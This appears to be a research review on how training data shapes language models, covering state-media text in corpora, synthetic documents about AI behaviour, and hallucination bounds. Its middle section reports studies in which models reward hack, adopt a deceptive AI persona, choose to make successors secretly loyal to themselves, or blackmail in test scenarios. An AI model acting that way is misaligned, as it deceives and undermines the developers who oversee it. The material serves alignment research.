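| Whole corpus | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.0010 | 985 |

If 1,000 equal publishers had supplied the smaller language too, the last figure would be 1,020. The index for the corpus barely changes whether one publisher writes half of that language's text or a thousandth of it. A developer would have to publish the index for each language to reveal such concentration, although a statistical agency might suppress a figure like that because one contributor dominates it.

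In real web data, the text in some languages comes largely from a few institutions. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched the FineWeb corpora, two large open collections of web text, for the web domains of state media outlets. They found 118 million articles in 114 languages. They count independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, but separate them from outlets whose content a government controls. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

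| Language | Pages from state media | Share of those pages from controlled outlets | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

The first figure is only 1.0% for Russian and 0.2% for Chinese, because those languages have so much other web text. Li and colleagues point out that news would be a better denominator than all pages. A model answering a question about a government probably draws more on news and politics than on recipes, and state media could make up a much larger share of that material.

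The sources in a corpus can become more concentrated without any government publishing more. Among English state media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the steep rise since late 2024 to publishers blocking web crawlers. The number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets changed far less. State media still makes up less than 1% of the English pages.

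The labels affect these figures considerably. Li and colleagues apply the 2025 labels to every year. Under those labels, the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, is classified as controlled, so 58.3% of American state media pages in English count as controlled. None would under the 2024 labels. With the 2022 labels, the figure for English as a whole would rise from 33% to 82%.

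### State-scripted text in Chinese web data

Counting pages by outlet misses text that a government wrote and others published. In the first of the six studies in *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the text itself. They used two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One contained about 530,000 newspaper articles that an earlier analysis had traced to scripts from China's central government. The other had about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of the country's leader, Xi Jinping.

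They compared these with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus made from web crawls. They measured similarity by the five-word sequences that two documents share, and counted a match when it reached 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two documents with 100 distinct sequences each would match if they shared at least 20. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above the threshold. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did.

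About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the rate was between 3% and 24%, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at roughly the overall rate. The rate for the whole language therefore understates how much state-coordinated text a model is trained on for the subjects the state cares about most.

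Most matching documents share only some passages with a state-coordinated article, and many are web pages that combine several unrelated items, so a match doesn't mean that the whole document is propaganda. Official phrases also spread through ordinary writing. But Waight and colleagues counted only some of the ways the Chinese state influences the media, so the true extent of its influence would be larger than they measured.

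They report that matches are 41 times as common as documents from Chinese Wikipedia's web domain. But when they searched for Wikipedia's text instead, they found it in 0.13% of documents, which lowers the ratio to about 12.

### From scripted news to a model's answers

Commercial developers don't disclose their corpora, so the second study tested whether their models had memorised state-coordinated text. The researchers selected 1,000 distinctive 20-word phrases and gave each model the first ten words of each. Five GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. The models therefore probably trained on such text, but the completion rates don't measure how much, because the researchers chose phrases that a model would be likely to memorise.

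The third study provides the most important evidence on whether the text has any effect. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta pretrained on very little Chinese, and continued pretraining separate copies on scripted news, on unscripted news from state-controlled newspapers, and on other Chinese web text. They matched the two sets of news by broad topic, year and length. Each copy then received the same post-training, mostly in English, before answering 144 questions about China.

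After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time when prompted in Chinese. The other texts also made its answers more favourable, but by less, and unscripted news had more effect than general web text. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After 64,000 examples, the model trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy, while the model trained on general web text still answered that it is an autocracy.

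Scripted news in simplified Chinese also had the largest effect on answers in simplified Chinese, followed by traditional Chinese, Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean. This is the same order as the number of tokens each shares with simplified Chinese. Answers in English changed too, but less. This supports the idea that a model draws especially on text in the language of the prompt.

The experiment gave similar results when repeated on Llama 3.1 8B, but it doesn't reproduce the training of a commercial model. As in Feng and colleagues' experiment with partisan text, each model trained on one kind of document at the end of its training, when new text has the most influence. Waight and colleagues stress this point. A model trained on all of CulturaX would see far more than 6,400 matching documents, but they would be mixed with a great deal of other text. The experiment varied the number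 of examples and not their share in a mixture, so its results can't be used to convert a match rate of 1.64% into a predicted change in answers.

The scripted news had a smaller effect when the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese. A developer that does a lot of post-training in Chinese might therefore weaken the influence of the pretraining text without removing any of it.

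### Commercial models and 37 countries

The fourth study asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants read each pair of answers and chose the one more favourable to its subject. Both answers were shown in the same language, so that language alone wouldn't reveal which had been translated. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time for questions about China, and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for other questions.

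All four commercial models tested were also more favourable to China in Chinese when a language model was the judge. The figure was 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. Several were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese. The fifth study found the same pattern for China with questions that users had put to ChatGPT or posted on two Chinese question-and-answer sites, so the pattern doesn't depend on the researchers' wording.

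The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries. Each is home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main national language, so text in that language is more likely to reflect the country's media. The researchers asked four models about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in English and in the national language. They compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

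Where the press was less free, the models were more likely to be favourable in the national language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, the models were about equally favourable in both languages or slightly less favourable in the national language. The pattern held with five other measures of media freedom, though it was weaker for one of them, a government's technical capacity to censor. It also mostly held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language.

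Newer models have long since replaced the ones that gave these answers. On a companion website, Waight and colleagues repeat the memorisation test, the comparison of Chinese and English answers, and the 37-country study with models that were current when the article came out in May 2026.

### Other explanations for the pattern

The 37-country study used press freedom as a stand-in for the amount of state-influenced text in each language, and didn't measure any corpus. Press freedom also varies with many other things. The six countries with the freest press are all Nordic or Baltic, and the six with the least free include Turkmenistan and Tajikistan, whose languages have far less web text. A model might write more blandly and positively in a language it handles badly.

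Waight and colleagues answer that objection well. If poor competence made the answers more positive, it should also make them more positive about other countries. When the researchers asked about the United States and China instead, they generally didn't find the same relationship with press freedom, although models answering in the languages of less free countries were somewhat favourable to China.

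Alternatively, people who write in Chinese may be more favourable to China than people who write in English, with or without government scripts. The training experiment suggests this explains part of the difference, because general Chinese web text also made the model more favourable to China. But scripted news had a larger effect, even compared with other news on broadly similar topics. The topic matching was coarse, so the two sets of news could still differ in subject as well as in who wrote them.

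The hardest alternative to rule out is that a model guesses where the user lives and adapts its answer to please them. A prompt in Chinese suggests a Chinese user, and *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* found that stating the user's country in English also affects a model's answers. Asking about other countries doesn't test this explanation, because a model that did this would be especially favourable to the user's own country. But the explanation accounts for the relationship with press freedom only if the model also flatters users from less free countries more.

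If users' presumed nationality is the main cause of the difference between Chinese and English answers, an English prompt from someone who says they live in China should produce much the same answer as a Chinese prompt. If the training text is the main cause, the prompt language should have a large effect of its own. A model trained from scratch without state-coordinated text would be a stronger test, but Waight and colleagues consider training many such models too expensive. They accept that each of their findings has other possible explanations, some benign, and argue that media control best explains all six together.

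The developer can also matter at least as much as the prompt language. DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, was more favourable to China than GPT-4o was on 99% of the researchers' prompts. Chinese regulation, post-training and a different corpus could all contribute to that gap, so attributing it to the share of Chinese text would be a mistake.

### What a list of web domains misses

Waight and colleagues' data suggest that removing government and news domains would do very little to limit state influence in the Chinese part of a corpus. Only 12.2% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain, compared with 7.64% of all Chinese documents. Removing every document from those domains would lower the match rate from 1.64% to only about 1.56%. The list of known domains probably missed some official sites, but it included more than 3,000 Chinese news websites.

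The rest of the matching text is scattered across the web. The domain of the Beijing committee of the Communist Party has the most matches, with 4,059 documents, but the top ten domains also include those of a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a fiction site. Together the ten account for less than 1% of the matches, so a Herfindahl index based on web domains would be close to zero, even though much of the shared wording comes from one government.

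This also helps explain why Li and colleagues found that state media made up only 0.2% of Chinese pages. They used a different corpus and definition, so the figure isn't directly comparable with 1.64%, but a count by web domain also leaves out copies on other sites. Their figures for smaller languages may be too low for the same reason. A page's domain doesn't always identify the author either. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that text outsiders add to public web pages can end up in training data.

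Developers can also filter by topic. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filter Russian-language data on subjects where they expect state propaganda. The paper argues that Russian law effectively criminalises public dissent from the state's position on LGBT rights, so Russian web pages on the subject will disproportionately express the official view. Many of those pages could have independent authors and share no wording with any government script, so neither a concentration index nor a search for copied text would detect the law's effect on the corpus.

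## Does the way a corpus describes AI predict how the model behaves?

Text about AI can change how a base model behaves when a prompt tells it that it is an AI. But in the main experiment on this question, the total amount of such text predicted the model's behavior poorly. Adding the same amount made the model slightly worse or much better, depending on how the AIs in the text behaved. Later tests on larger models have had mixed results, especially tests of finished assistants on realistic tasks.

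### From statements about AI to behaviour

Corpora contain a lot of writing about AI, from science fiction to research papers on how AI systems might deceive their developers. If a prompt begins "You are an AI assistant", the most likely continuation depends partly on what AIs do in the corpus. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that training on stories and papers about AIs that lie or resist shutdown makes a model more likely to do the same.

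For a corpus's descriptions of AI to shape a model's behaviour, the model has to learn from statements about a character how to behave as that character. Researchers call this out-of-context learning, because the relevant statements are in the training data and not in the prompt. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a simple case, in which a model was fine-tuned on sentences like "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When a prompt then told the model that it was Latent's AI, it combined the two facts and answered in German.

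Anthropic researchers found a similar effect with bad behaviour, in an experiment that AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* summarises. They trained Claude on invented articles about its tendency to reward hack, which means gaming a task's scoring instead of doing the task. Claude reward hacked more after training on articles that said it did so constantly than after articles that said it never did.

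Claude 4 may be an example from outside the laboratory. According to Transformer, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own research, probably because it had trained on published transcripts. But none of this shows how much ordinary text about AI matters in a full pretraining corpus. Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who studies self-fulfilling misalignment, told Transformer that it was still "pretty hypothetical".

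### Four corpora

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled experiment on the hypothesis. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and midtrained on another 50 billion. They trained one on the unfiltered text. For another, they used a list of words and phrases to remove text about AI, then repeated some of the remaining text to replace it.

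The other two models trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. In these documents, an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves either well or badly. They include news articles, research papers and film plots, and they explain why the AI rejected the alternative.

The test has 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts about AI safety. It based 2,671 of them on articles and podcasts, and the synthetic documents cover the same scenarios. It based the other 1,503 on a textbook, and Tice and colleagues generated no documents for those. They asked the models every question in eight formats, which included both orders of the answers.

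| Pretraining corpus | Text about AI, share of tokens | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 9.3% | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | near 0% | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 10.2% | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 10.2% | 9% | 6% |

The shares in the second column combine the text that the word list flagged with the synthetic text. A model that guessed at random would make the misaligned choice half the time, so scores of 45% and 51% are close to chance, while a score of 9% is evidence of a strong preference for behaving well.

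### The same share with opposite effects

Of the unfiltered and filtered models, the one trained on more text about AI makes more misaligned choices. A straight line through just these two scores predicts about 46% misaligned choices for a model trained on a corpus with a 10.2% share of text about AI. The two models trained with that share scored 51% and 9%.

The 9.3% figure is also rough. Tice and colleagues designed the word list to catch all 230 examples of text about hostile AIs and similar beings in a hand-labelled set, while flagging less than 10% of the training data. The list therefore also flags plenty of harmless technical writing about machine learning. A stricter list would give a lower share for the same corpus.

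A better statistic would measure the balance between good and bad AI behaviour in the corpus, like the stance scores that Ceron and colleagues computed for policies. That balance might also explain why the good examples had so much more effect than the bad ones. Tice and colleagues describe natural examples of well-behaved AI as rare. If so, 5 billion tokens of good examples would change the balance greatly, while the same amount of bad examples would mostly add more of what the corpus already contained.

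But the balance wouldn't be enough to predict behavior either. Tice and colleagues also tried adding fiction to midtraining, including classics such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to give the hero a kind and loyal AI companion. The fiction reduced misaligned choices far less than the synthetic documents they used in midtraining, even though it had 881 million tokens and the documents had roughly 500 million. They suggest this may be because most of the words in a story describe plot and scenery, or because a model this small can't apply lessons from a story to a question about designing its successor.

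Removing text about AI also raised the base model's scores for traits such as narcissism and psychopathy on a personality questionnaire. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model had learned little about how an AI should behave, which pushed its answers towards chance. A low share of text about AI may therefore predict an ill-defined character more than a good one.

### Late text and post-training

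Tice and colleagues repeated the experiment, adding the synthetic documents only during midtraining or only in a short extra stage after it. They then gave every model the same post-training, supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The table shows how often the models made misaligned choices on the questions with matching documents. For the last column, the prompt also included an instruction for the assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless.

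| Synthetic documents | Synthetic tokens | Base model | Assistant | Assistant told to be harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, unfiltered corpus | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| None, filtered corpus | 0 | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Good behaviour, throughout | 5.5B | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Good behaviour, midtraining only | 0.5B | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Good behaviour, after midtraining | 0.5B | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
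| Bad behaviour, throughout | 5.5B | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Bad behaviour, midtraining only | 0.5B | 67.2% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| Bad behaviour, after midtraining | 0.5B | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |

For base models, half a billion tokens near the end of training had more effect than eleven times as many spread throughout it. Ranking these models by a figure for the whole corpus would therefore put them in the wrong order.

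Tice and colleagues conclude that adding good examples only in midtraining provides most of the benefit. Base models get all of it. For assistants, midtraining alone achieves about 80% of the full reduction when the prompt asks for harmlessness and about half when it doesn't. Adding the examples after midtraining achieves at least 90% of the reduction in both cases. Developers can try this on an existing model without repeating months of pretraining.

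Before this experiment, AI Futures Project had argued that post-training would matter much more than pretraining text. It was responding to complaints that scenarios like its own *AI 2027*, one of the sources of the test questions, could make AI misbehave. In the reward-hacking study, every kind of post-training aimed at the model's behaviour greatly reduced the cheating.

The table partly supports its view. Post-training shrank the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models from 14 points to 4. The assistant whose corpus had good examples throughout still made misaligned choices much less often than the unfiltered one, and its score stayed low after further fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions and Python code. But good examples did not protect against harmful fine-tuning. Training on bad medical advice or risky financial tips made all four main models broadly misaligned.

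The strangest result is that the model trained on bad examples throughout was the worst of the four main base models, but made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model after post-training. Tice and colleagues compare this to the experiment in which 4chan text made toxicity easier to remove. Bad examples may likewise make misalignment easier to remove, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of documents made the assistant worse when the model trained on them only near the end.

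The model's score had also fallen sharply early in midtraining, even though the share of bad examples hadn't changed, and Tice and colleagues have no explanation for that. Chance may have played a part. They trained one model per corpus, at about $35,000 each, and their margins of error cover only differences between prompts.

### How much the questions measure

Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this but say that models of this size can't do long tasks. To check that the questions measure something sensible, they tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which made the misaligned choice less than 1% of the time when told to be harmless and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI. The right answers are therefore obvious to a capable model, so the test can detect crude misalignment but probably not subtle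 misalignment.

The synthetic documents also closely match the questions, so the models could have learned the answers to specific dilemmas. The held-out questions provide fairly good evidence against this, because examples of good behavior reduced misaligned choices on them from 40% to 6%. But the same model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, and both sets cover the standard worries of AI safety researchers. On the personality questionnaire, where the questions are less similar to the documents, post-training removed most of the differences between models.

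Tone could matter too, since documents about AIs that betray people are presumably gloomier than documents about AIs that don't. Tice and colleagues didn't control for tone. *Social Priors* (2026), which studies how descriptions of AI users affect a model's trust and cooperation, controls for it with two extra generated corpora of 14.94 million tokens each, one about good fortune and the other about misfortune. Neither describes how people treat one another, so if only the documents about people's conduct change a model's behaviour, tone alone can't be the cause.

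Other differences between models can matter as much as these documents. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 assistant made the misaligned choice on 15.2% of the questions with matching documents, close to the 13.2% for the model with good examples throughout. Tice and colleagues borrowed much of their post-training recipe from Olmo 3 but left out its reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at practice tasks.

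### Larger models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* is the most direct follow-up. In March 2026, the company reported training a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents. One copy got the good examples, another got the bad ones, and a third skipped this stage. All three then had reasoning training on mathematics and code, but no safety training.

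On the original questions, the copies ranked as Tice and colleagues would predict, though the gaps were smaller. The gaps mostly disappeared in tests based on conversations. The copy with good examples did better on a test of blackmail, but the copy with bad examples did better on a test of concern for human wellbeing. On average, the three copies didn't differ significantly in tests where the model carries out tasks, such as coding problems it can pass only by cheating.

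The two copies trained on the documents did at least as well as the third on every conversation test. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made alignment more prominent to the model, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. If that is right, the amount of text about AI misbehaviour could matter more on some tests than the lesson it teaches, which is the opposite of what Tice and colleagues found. The comparison can't establish this, because the third copy also had less training overall.

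In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when post-training conflicts with the midtraining documents. They midtrained models of up to 110 billion parameters on text about AI clerks who assign crews to trading voyages. In one version of the text the clerks follow a charter of fair rules, and in the other they maximise profit. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice.

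When the motives conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time after training on charter documents, and chose profit 92% of the time after training on profit documents. This agrees with Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), who found that identical fine-tuning can lead to different values depending on the documents that come before it. But when Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples with examples favouring profit, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, down from 90%. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so the documents predicted its stated values much better than its behaviour.

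Anthropic had more success when Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave) and on stories about admirable AIs. The training reduced the blackmail rate in a fictional test from 65% to 19%, though neither the documents nor the stories targeted blackmail. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning for harmlessness. Anthropic has used these techniques in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

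Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a test when the prompt gave the AI a different name. This fits the hypothesis well. Post-training had shaped the character called Claude, so under another name the model may have relied on its corpus's descriptions of AIs in general.

The two companies' results don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI reused documents about generic AIs and followed them with training for capability, while Anthropic wrote documents about a particular character and reinforced that character afterwards. Even at Anthropic, just 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas cut the average misbehaviour rate in three tests from 22% to about 1%. *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits* (McDougall, Conmy and Nanda, 2026) likewise reports that fine-tuning on conversations instilled traits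 robustly in Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

### How models describe themselves

A model's claims about its own nature are easier to trace, because a researcher can search for the exact wording. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) looked for the source of the standard denial of consciousness in small versions of Pythia and Olmo 2. The denial was almost absent from the pretraining corpora but common in the example conversations used for fine-tuning. For Olmo 2, those conversations total about 0.6 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion in pretraining.

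Fine-tuning made the models talk about themselves as AIs by default, and preference training then suppressed their claims to be conscious. When Šekrst removed the formatting that marks speaker turns, the models largely behaved like base models again. Counting denials of consciousness in the pretraining corpus would have helped very little in predicting how often the assistants would make them.

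## What do counts of facts and word pairings predict?

The number of facts that a corpus states only once sets a rough minimum on how often a well-calibrated base model makes up facts of the same kind. Counts of words that occur together help predict which stereotypes a base model prefers. Both counts reveal less about an assistant, because post-training can change how readily it guesses and how strong its stereotypes are.

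### Estimating what a sample has missed

Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the catch. Good-Turing estimation, which Alan Turing originated and I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species as 20/100. The reasoning is that if we set aside each butterfly in turn, its species is missing from the other 99 in exactly 20 of the 100 cases.

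The algebra agrees. A species with probability p turns up exactly once in n catches with probability n·p(1 − p)^(n−1). Adding this up over all species and dividing by n gives the expected share of one-off catches:

Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1)

This is also the probability that the nth catch is a new species. The result holds regardless of how many species there are or how common each one is.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) applies the same idea to facts. Its monofact rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number of observations of facts. If a corpus has 10,000 observations and 2,000 facts appear once, the rate is 20%. This can differ from the share of distinct facts that appear once. If the other 8,000 observations cover 1,000 facts eight times each, two thirds of the distinct facts appear once, but the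 monofact rate is still 20%.

### From unseen facts to false statements

In this literature, a hallucination is a plausible but false statement. Kalai and Vempala prove that a calibrated model hallucinates at roughly the monofact rate or higher.

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for other percentages. For a language model, Kalai and Vempala group statements by the probability the model gives them. The model is calibrated if, within each group, that probability equals the average frequency of the statements in real text. Miscalibration measures how far the model is from this, on a scale from 0 to 1.

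In the example, about 20% of the facts in new text won't be in the corpus, so a calibrated model should give about 20% of its probability to unseen statements. But it can't distinguish the true unseen statements from the false ones, which vastly outnumber them, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

The full bound is

rate of false statements ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 3r/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

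Here n is the number of observations, r is the ratio of true statements to plausible false ones, and δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails. With a monofact rate of 20% and miscalibration of 5%, the first two terms give 15%. With so few observations, the last term is 6.2 percentage points at 99% confidence (δ = 0.01). If there are a million plausible falsehoods for every fact, the third term is only 0.03 points, and the guaranteed rate is about 8.8%. With a million observations and the same two rates, the guaranteed rate would be 14.4%.

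The third term can also make the bound useless. A person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so r is 1/364 and the term is 82 points. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a later version in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that reduces this term to about half a point and also covers prompts and answers of "I don't know". But its sampling term is much larger. With 10,000 observations that term is 90 points, which again makes the bound useless, while with a billion it is half a point.

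The bound is a minimum, and a badly trained model can state falsehoods far more often. Both papers also prove that a calibrated model's rate needn't be much higher than the monofact rate, so the same assumptions can't yield a much higher minimum. Only a miscalibrated model can go below this minimum. For example, a model that only repeated its training documents would never state a falsehood, but it would give no probability to the unseen 20%, so its miscalibration would be about 20% and the bound would fall to zero.

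### Which facts the bound covers

The theorem assumes that the documents are independent samples from an unchanging source, that each contains at most one fact, and that all the facts are true. It also assumes that the facts follow no rule, so the corpus gives no evidence about which unseen statements are true. Kalai and Vempala's example is who ate what for lunch, where and when. The theorem doesn't apply to arithmetic, because a model can learn the rule and correctly answer sums it has never seen.

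Researchers therefore have to calculate the monofact rate separately for each type of fact. Perhaps half of all posts about lunch describe a meal that no other document mentions. Few references to academic papers would be monofacts, since authors list their papers on their websites and several indexes repeat them. Kalai and Vempala thus see no statistical reason for models to invent references. They suggest that limited capacity may explain why models became notorious for doing so anyway.

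The rate also doesn't predict popular misconceptions, which a corpus may repeat thousands of times. Models that write like web pages tend to do worse on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests for such misconceptions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues treat these errors as a separate problem of bad training data.

The theorem also uses an unusual definition of truth. Das and Srivastava (2026) point out in *Innovation* that a statement counts as a fact if the source of the documents could have produced it. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it wrote something true that Wikipedia doesn't contain.

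Measuring the monofact rate on a real corpus would be hard. A search tool that matches exact wording would count two paraphrases of one fact as two monofacts, which makes the rate too high. Repeating pages during training makes it too low. If a developer uses a page seven times, its facts no longer look like monofacts, but the repetition provides no new evidence about how many facts the corpus is missing.

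### Varying the rate on purpose

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran the first experiments on the bound. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. The training data was 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. By changing how unevenly the records repeated, they raised the monofact rate from 0% to 100%, and the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. This is consistent with the theorem because miscalibration also rose.

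They then fine-tuned four older language models on invented biographies, with monofact rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower rates again led to fewer false statements. But the number of training examples stayed at 10,000, so lowering the monofact rate also reduced the number of different biographies. The training set must have had at least 9,980 different biographies at the highest rate and at most 5,775 at the lowest. A model with fewer biographies to learn might make fewer mistakes for that reason alone.

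Their other experiment avoids this problem by keeping the biographies the same and making the model overconfident about some of them. At a monofact rate of 27.65%, they repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training. For T5-Small, the smallest model, false statements fell by roughly 40%, and accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. Without the repetition, accuracy kept improving slowly but the rate of false statements stayed higher.

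The timing that worked depended on the type of model. Late repetition increased false statements in the two GPT-2 models, and early repetition reduced them by only 8 to 10%. GPT-2 has the same general design as most current assistants, so the 40% figure is a poor estimate of what a developer could expect today. Repetition may also make a model bring up the repeated facts too often.

These results suggest a drawback to removing duplicates from a corpus. Deduplication is mainly meant to stop models from memorising text and help them generalise, but it can also turn a fact that appeared on many pages into a monofact.

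### Discoveries come from unseen statements too

A model that never says anything outside its training data can't make a discovery. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) extends the theory by dropping the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. In science, some guesses are much better than others. If each promising guess has a 50% chance of being right, a model that makes such guesses will average one discovery for every false statement. If the chance is 20%, it will average one discovery for every four false statements.

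They fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemma 3 12B to propose a material with specified properties. They trained the models on the November 2024 version of a database and tested them on materials that first appeared in the September 2025 version. A model found a material only if it named that exact material. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of test materials that gpt-oss-20b found within 16 attempts rose from 21.3% to 27.8%. A second task, editing DNA sequences, showed the same pattern.

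A "monofact" here is a combination of chemical elements that appears in only one training example. Water and hydrogen peroxide would count as two examples of the same combination. The experiment therefore varies how rare the combinations are, which is related to but different from Kalai and Vempala's statistic.

Unlike Miao and Kearns, Uzunoglu and colleagues separated rarity from variety, by keeping 5,000 distinct combinations in every training set of 10,000 examples. At a monofact rate of 0%, each combination had two examples. At 40%, 4,000 combinations had one example each and the other 1,000 had six. Discoveries still increased with the monofact rate, so variety alone can't explain the effect. The effect disappeared when the models trained on the second set of data three or five times instead of once. In those runs, miscalibration rose with the monofact rate, which the theory predicts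 would weaken the relationship between that rate and discoveries.

Whether a higher monofact rate led to more false proposals depended on the test. On unseen materials from the 2024 database, a higher rate produced more discoveries and more false proposals. On the newer materials, 98 to 99% of proposals were outside the training data regardless of the rate, so a higher rate meant more discoveries and fewer false proposals. The monofact rate is a better guide to how often a model goes beyond its training data than to how often the resulting proposals are false.

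### Why assistants still guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for calibrated base models. Pretraining encourages calibration because correcting probabilities that are systematically too high or too low reduces a model's loss. Post-training need not preserve calibration. A system that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

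They argue that assistants still do because most tests reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the other gives only partial credit. If a model has a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and admitting ignorance earns none. Developers who select models by score will therefore tend to select ones that guess.

They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then expects

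p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, and guessing with a 20% chance of being right loses seven points on average.

If two developers trained the same base model, each with one of these scoring rules, their assistants could differ greatly in how often they state falsehoods. The corpus's monofact rate would be the same for both. It might still help predict which questions the assistants don't know the answers to, but not whether they would admit it.

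Some errors have little to do with rare facts or guessing. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, counted them correctly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues assume that the two models had similar training data, and attribute the difference to DeepSeek-V3 being worse at the task.

### From repeated facts to a simple internal rule

Repetition also affects how a model stores facts. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied relations such as the one between musicians and their instruments. When a model processes "Miles Davis plays the", one list of numbers inside it represents Miles Davis, and a later list determines the prediction "trumpet". The relation is linear if the same simple formula turns the first list into the second for every musician:

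prediction = W × subject + b

W is a table of numbers and b is a list of numbers, both fixed for the whole relation. To test a formula, the researchers used it to edit the model's representations. For example, they edited its representation of Miles Davis so that the model would predict "guitar" instead. The relation's causality score is the share of these edits that work.

Researchers counted how often the subject and object of each fact appeared in the same training sequence, searching about two trillion tokens for some 10,000 terms. A relation's average count correlated with its causality score at 0.82. Counts of the subject or object alone predicted the score less well. Scores were consistently above 0.9 once the average count passed roughly 1,000 for OLMo (7 billion parameters), 2,000 for GPT-J (6 billion), and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo (1 billion).

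These thresholds held throughout training, even though a thousand appearances make up a share of the training data almost 50 times larger after 41 billion tokens than after two trillion. For these relations, the number of examples therefore seems to matter more than their share. This may not apply to toxicity, which isn't a relation between pairs of names, and the 4chan experiments couldn't separate number from share.

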